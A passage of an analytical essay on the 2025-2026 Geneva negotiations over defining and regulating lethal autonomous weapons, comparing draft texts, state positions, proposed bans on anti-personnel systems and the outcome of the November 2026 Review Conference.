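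The version adopted in September covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target without intervention by its operator, and the engagement must be one that "results in loss of life". According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch said just before the group adopted its report that he understood the words "is capable of" in this paragraph to apply to everything after them. A Harpy would therefore count even on a flight in which it destroyed an unattended radar and killed nobody.

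He added that a system's purpose or primary function does not matter, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on these. American policy classifies systems by intended use, so the same missile could count as semi-autonomous under that policy and autonomous under the definition discussed in Geneva.

Governments also argued about weapons sent against a group of targets. The paragraph distinguishes a "specific group of targets" from a set of potential targets or their characteristics. The chair describes a specific group as one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they approve only a category and the system works out which members to attack, the weapon remains covered. The US directive draws a similar line. If other governments accept the chair's reading, it would stop a government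 from relabelling a hunt for "hostile persons" as an attack on a group that a human had chosen. The reading does not settle what happens when a formation scatters.

The new phrase "operating together" is looser than the older "functionally integrated". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari gives the example of a weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the station, so under the older wording the station would not have been part of the weapon. Under the new wording it might be, and governments might then have to conduct a legal review of equipment that is not a weapon. However, In den Bosch thought the two phrases meant much the same.

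The looser phrase is probably an improvement for target categories. In a network, one sensor may detect a man, a program on a distant server may label him hostile, and a drone may fire. The rule for who counts as hostile is then on the server, and a definition that covered only the drone would not include it.

South Africa wanted the definition to cover systems that can "positively identify" a target, hoping to introduce more certainty. This would probably have backfired, because a weapon that was bad at identifying targets could have fallen outside the definition, and the rules would not have applied to it. The adopted wording omits "positively".

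### Limits on targets, time and place

Under the December draft, states should ensure that those responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects. One of the measures it lists is to limit "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". The drafters have identified the right things to limit, since these are the main ones that can grow while a rule requiring human approval stays the same. Before the rolling text, the group's 2023 report had already called for limits on target types, duration and scope, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

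The December draft contains no figures for any of the four. CCW members have agreed on figures before, in their 1996 protocol on mines. It requires that at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines delivered from a distance destroy themselves within 30 days, and that no more than one in a thousand still work after 120 days. A similar limit on how long an autonomous weapon may search would be easy to write but much harder to agree on, because a reasonable time for hunting submarines in open sea would be far too long over a town.

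Several other provisions changed between December and September:

| Subject | December 2025 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components of a weapon | "Functionally integrated" | "Functionally integrated" | "Operating together" |
| Use only against military objects | Included | Dropped | Not among the changes the chair announced |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Not required in those terms | Added | Chair clarifies disputed terms |
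| Making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States "shall refrain" | Still included | Dropped |

The requirements added in June would help most with vague categories. Acheson's account of a January consultation with observers, in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (2026), records complaints that the December draft lacked language on predictability, traceability and reliability. An August ICRC paper shows that by the summer the draft required all three, as well as explainability. The draft also required tests in realistic and variable environments. A military that had to explain why its software matched a particular man to "hostile" would first have to decide what it meant by the word.

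Some governments objected that these were not agreed legal terms. When in den Bosch presented a revised draft on 3 September, he acknowledged this objection and said he had clarified what the terms required because many delegations cared about the paragraph (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, transcript).

He also weakened the wording to require only that something "can be understood", because it is difficult to ensure that someone understands it. The operator in the convoy case had never heard of the engineer's rule about three vehicles driving together. Under the new wording, a clear manual might meet the requirement even if the operator never opened it.

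A different problem led in den Bosch to remove the paragraph on making and acquiring weapons and leave the subject to future negotiations. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken duties states already had. Austria and Brazil said they regretted his decision.

Another measure limits the changes a weapon can make to its own instructions. Under the December text, states were to ensure that a system could not "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during use. In September the chair introduced "material" across the text because he found terms such as "substantially" unhelpfully ambiguous. "Material" is a familiar legal term, but it still leaves room for argument. If a weapon learns during a flight that people carrying shovels often plant bombs,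 people could disagree about whether that is a material change to the target category or a better way of applying it.

This measure restricts only the machine, so staff could still widen a category or lower the match threshold. The December draft separately recommended a legal review of any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Several small modifications might each be too small to require review, as with the American test of substantial change.

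Delegations also disagreed about the phrase for the human role. The December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". On 31 August, Britain supported "control and human judgment" instead, arguing that only people exercise judgement, while states put in place measures of control over their systems. Türkiye used the same order in its comments on 4 September. With the words reversed, "human" clearly applies only to judgement, so a government could say that a timer and a map boundary supplied the control.

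### "Hostile persons", for a week, across a city

Suppose a commander approves the category "hostile persons" for a week across a city where civilians still live. The weapon plainly falls within the definition, because it picks its own targets from a category. The December draft then has several provisions that could apply:

| Provision | Would it stop the order? |
|---|---|
| No weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cannot be used lawfully | Probably not, if the weapon could be used lawfully somewhere else |
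| No use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires | Probably, but it depends on how a state reads IHL |
| A human must assess the legal obligations | No, if a lawyer approves the order before launch |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and engagements | Only if someone judges these limits too loose |
| No significant change by the system to its own parameters | Only if the weapon changes them during the week |
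| A way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a self-destruct mechanism | No |
| A defined perimeter, and use only against military objects | Yes, if "objects" excludes people |

The ban on effects that nobody can anticipate and limit is the strongest provision still in the summer drafts. By the invented figures for the checkpoint town, only about 17 of every 100 openly armed men would be fighters. A commander who treated carrying a rifle as the sign of hostility would expect most strikes to kill civilians, and no reasonable reading of the law permits that.

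The case is harder to judge when the weapon is more accurate. Suppose tests suggest that one strike in ten will hit someone who is not a lawful target, and the commander allows 200 strikes. The commander could claim to have anticipated 20 wrongful deaths and to have limited them with the cap. This defense fails on the ICRC's view that users must ensure every strike will be lawful. A government that reads the law as requiring only feasible precautions might defend the order, especially if its soldiers had hit unlawful targets more often in the same streets. The draft doesn't resolve this disagreement, because it adds nothing to what IHL already requires. The one-in-ten figure would also depend on what the testers had counted as hostile.

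The measure that lists limits on target type, duration, area and number of engagements gives even more discretion. A staff officer could enter "hostile persons", a week, the city and 200, and report that the operation was limited. The limits must also make the effects adequately predictable and controllable, but the officer's own government would judge whether they did.

The restriction to "military objects" was the only provision in the December draft that could have stopped the order without such a judgement. IHL normally uses "objects" for things, so a literal reading would rule out targeting people with autonomous weapons. The drafters may have meant "military objectives", the usual legal term, which some lawyers take to include soldiers. The provision also used only "should". Even so, it was the draft's clearest limit on target categories, and it was later removed.

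### Should states ban weapons that target people?

The ICRC wants two additions. The first would ban autonomous weapons designed or used so that people trigger them by being present, coming near or touching them. This closely follows the definition in the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. It would also ban any other autonomous weapons with a target profile that represents people. The second addition would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature.

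Its reasons go beyond the difficulty of recognising surrender or injury. If armies develop such weapons, police forces may acquire them too, and human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Criminals and armed groups could also obtain or modify them. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on 3 December, again called for a specific ban on anti-personnel systems.

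Sri Lanka supported an unconditional ban on 31 August. The Holy See went further and asked for a ban on autonomous weapons whose use can be expected to cause incidental loss of civilian life. Both statements are in a separate transcript, also titled *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026). The Holy See's rule would be much stricter than proportionality, since it would forbid a strike on an important radar if one civilian was likely to die.

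Stop Killer Robots (2025), an international coalition of campaign groups, asked governments to keep the definition of autonomous weapons wide. It wants prohibitions, positive obligations and meaningful human control, and urges states to "reject the automation of killing". A wide definition would help because the rules would not cover any weapon it left out. But it also makes strict rules harder to accept, since they would apply to systems such as Phalanx that navies have used for decades. Most governments favour banning some weapons and regulating the rest, which is a sensible way to address this problem.

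A ban on target profiles that represent people would rule out "hostile persons" as a target category. An inspector could enforce it by looking at the profile, and no one would have to decide whether a week was too long. But the ban would also forbid some uses that seem defensible, such as a gun that fires only at somebody who is shooting at a checkpoint.

Limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature would affect state armies and armed groups unevenly. A state army has many tanks and radars, which its enemies could lawfully target with autonomous weapons. An armed group that travels in borrowed pickups has few such objects, and the army could not use autonomous weapons to target the pickups. Some governments will find that intolerable, but they could still attack a pickup that a person had selected, and the restriction would protect everyone in the area who owns an ordinary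 pickup. The restriction is reasonable where civilians are present, but harder to justify in an empty desert.

### China's definition and the case for existing law

China has proposed a much narrower ban. In a 2022 working paper for the talks it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It listed five basic features of the unacceptable kind:

- The weapon is lethal.
- It has no human intervention or control throughout its task.
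- Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately, whatever the conditions and targets.
- It can evolve through its own learning in ways that exceed human expectations.

If China's proposed ban covers only weapons with all five features, an off switch would exempt almost any design. A weapon that hunted "hostile persons" for a week would be acceptable as long as someone could recall it. The ban would also add little because a weapon that kills regardless of its target is already unlawful. However, major military powers might sign it, and it would address machines that change in ways their makers did not foresee. China also says that acceptable weapons must remain under human control and comply with IHL, but its proposal lets each army choose its target categories.

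The United States prefers voluntary norms. It argued in a 2018 paper for the talks that autonomy could reduce civilian casualties, for example by making weapons more accurate, and that a ban might therefore stop states from developing weapons that would save lives. Russia contends that international humanitarian law already governs these weapons. According to Jurist, it wants the talks to balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests.

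Türkiye gave the most detailed version of this position when it explained on 4 September why it could join the consensus. It understands each "must" in the text as referring to duties a state already has. Because Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, it does not accept that duties found there bind it through this text. It holds that the references to control and human judgement create no new standard and do not require constant human control. It also opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

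One of Türkiye's reservations concerns target categories. It reads the paragraph on mission parameters as not preventing a system from acting autonomously within parameters that a human authorised earlier. Its examples, navigation and self-protection, are fairly harmless. But if the authorised parameter is "hostile persons", this reading means the system may also decide who is hostile.

The argument that existing law is enough has some merit, because the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions already forbid the worst version of the order for the city, and a new treaty would not restrain an army that ignores the old ones. However, the existing rules let each government decide how specific a category must be and how long one approval may last. Several governments clearly think they should keep that freedom. Others want fixed limits so that they can hold another army to a more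 exact standard than its own view of what was appropriate.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for negotiations grew before the parties met in November to review the convention. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70. France, Germany and Pakistan were among the countries that joined Brazil's statement on 31 August. The African Group also called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, though it did not want the rules to constrain lawful development and purchases for defence.

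Not all of the text's supporters were enthusiastic about it. Switzerland called the September revision a minimum basis for moving forward. Human Rights Watch said in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the adopted report did not fully reflect the progress made but was enough to begin negotiating.

The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November and ran into Saturday 21 November, a day longer than planned. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a count made halfway through the week, suggests that 98 states backed the idea, a number equal to about three-quarters of the convention's membership. According to Jurist, though, some of the 98 were only open to negotiating a binding instrument. The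 United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and their opposition was enough to block it under the consensus rule.

The parties instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, also says that the parties left the question of legal force to the group's recommendation.

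The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided over the talks, and his government called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted and complained that it delayed a ban on anti-personnel systems. Ziegler (2026) reported the result under the title *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

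The Swiss description is defensible, since the group previously had to formulate elements and now has to draft an instrument. But the states that object to a binding protocol can block a recommendation to adopt one by withholding consensus. Even if they agree to the recommendation in 2028, the parties will still have to adopt the protocol, which will bind only governments that accept it.

The mandate also does not guarantee that the instrument will ban target profiles of people, restrict weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, or set a maximum search time. Each side can raise its proposals again, and governments that found the September text too strict can try to weaken it.

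### The General Assembly

The UN General Assembly offers another route, because it can act by majority vote. A December 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. He reported in July 2024, and WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2025) reproduces part of his report. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations in New York. Their programme, included in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), covers legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical questions. The consultations were open to states outside the CCW but had no power to draft a treaty.

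In November 2025, the Assembly's disarmament committee backed another resolution by 156 votes to 5, but two of the main military powers, the United States and Russia, voted against it.

Assembly resolutions do not bind governments, but the Assembly can convene treaty negotiations or adopt a treaty text by vote. In 2013 it adopted the Arms Trade Treaty after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus, and in 2017 a conference it had convened adopted the treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban. Governments could also negotiate outside the UN, as they did for the 1997 mine ban. According to Le Poidevin, in den Bosch warned in March that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the Geneva talks failed.

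A treaty written by willing states could include the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which is very unlikely to survive a consensus negotiation. The treaty would bind those states and might make such weapons harder for others to justify or sell. But it would probably not bind the armies most likely to use them, and even its members might leave under pressure, as several European countries recently left the anti-personnel mine ban because of the threat from Russia.

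As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the Assembly has opened treaty negotiations. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. The Geneva group does not have to make its recommendation until 2028.
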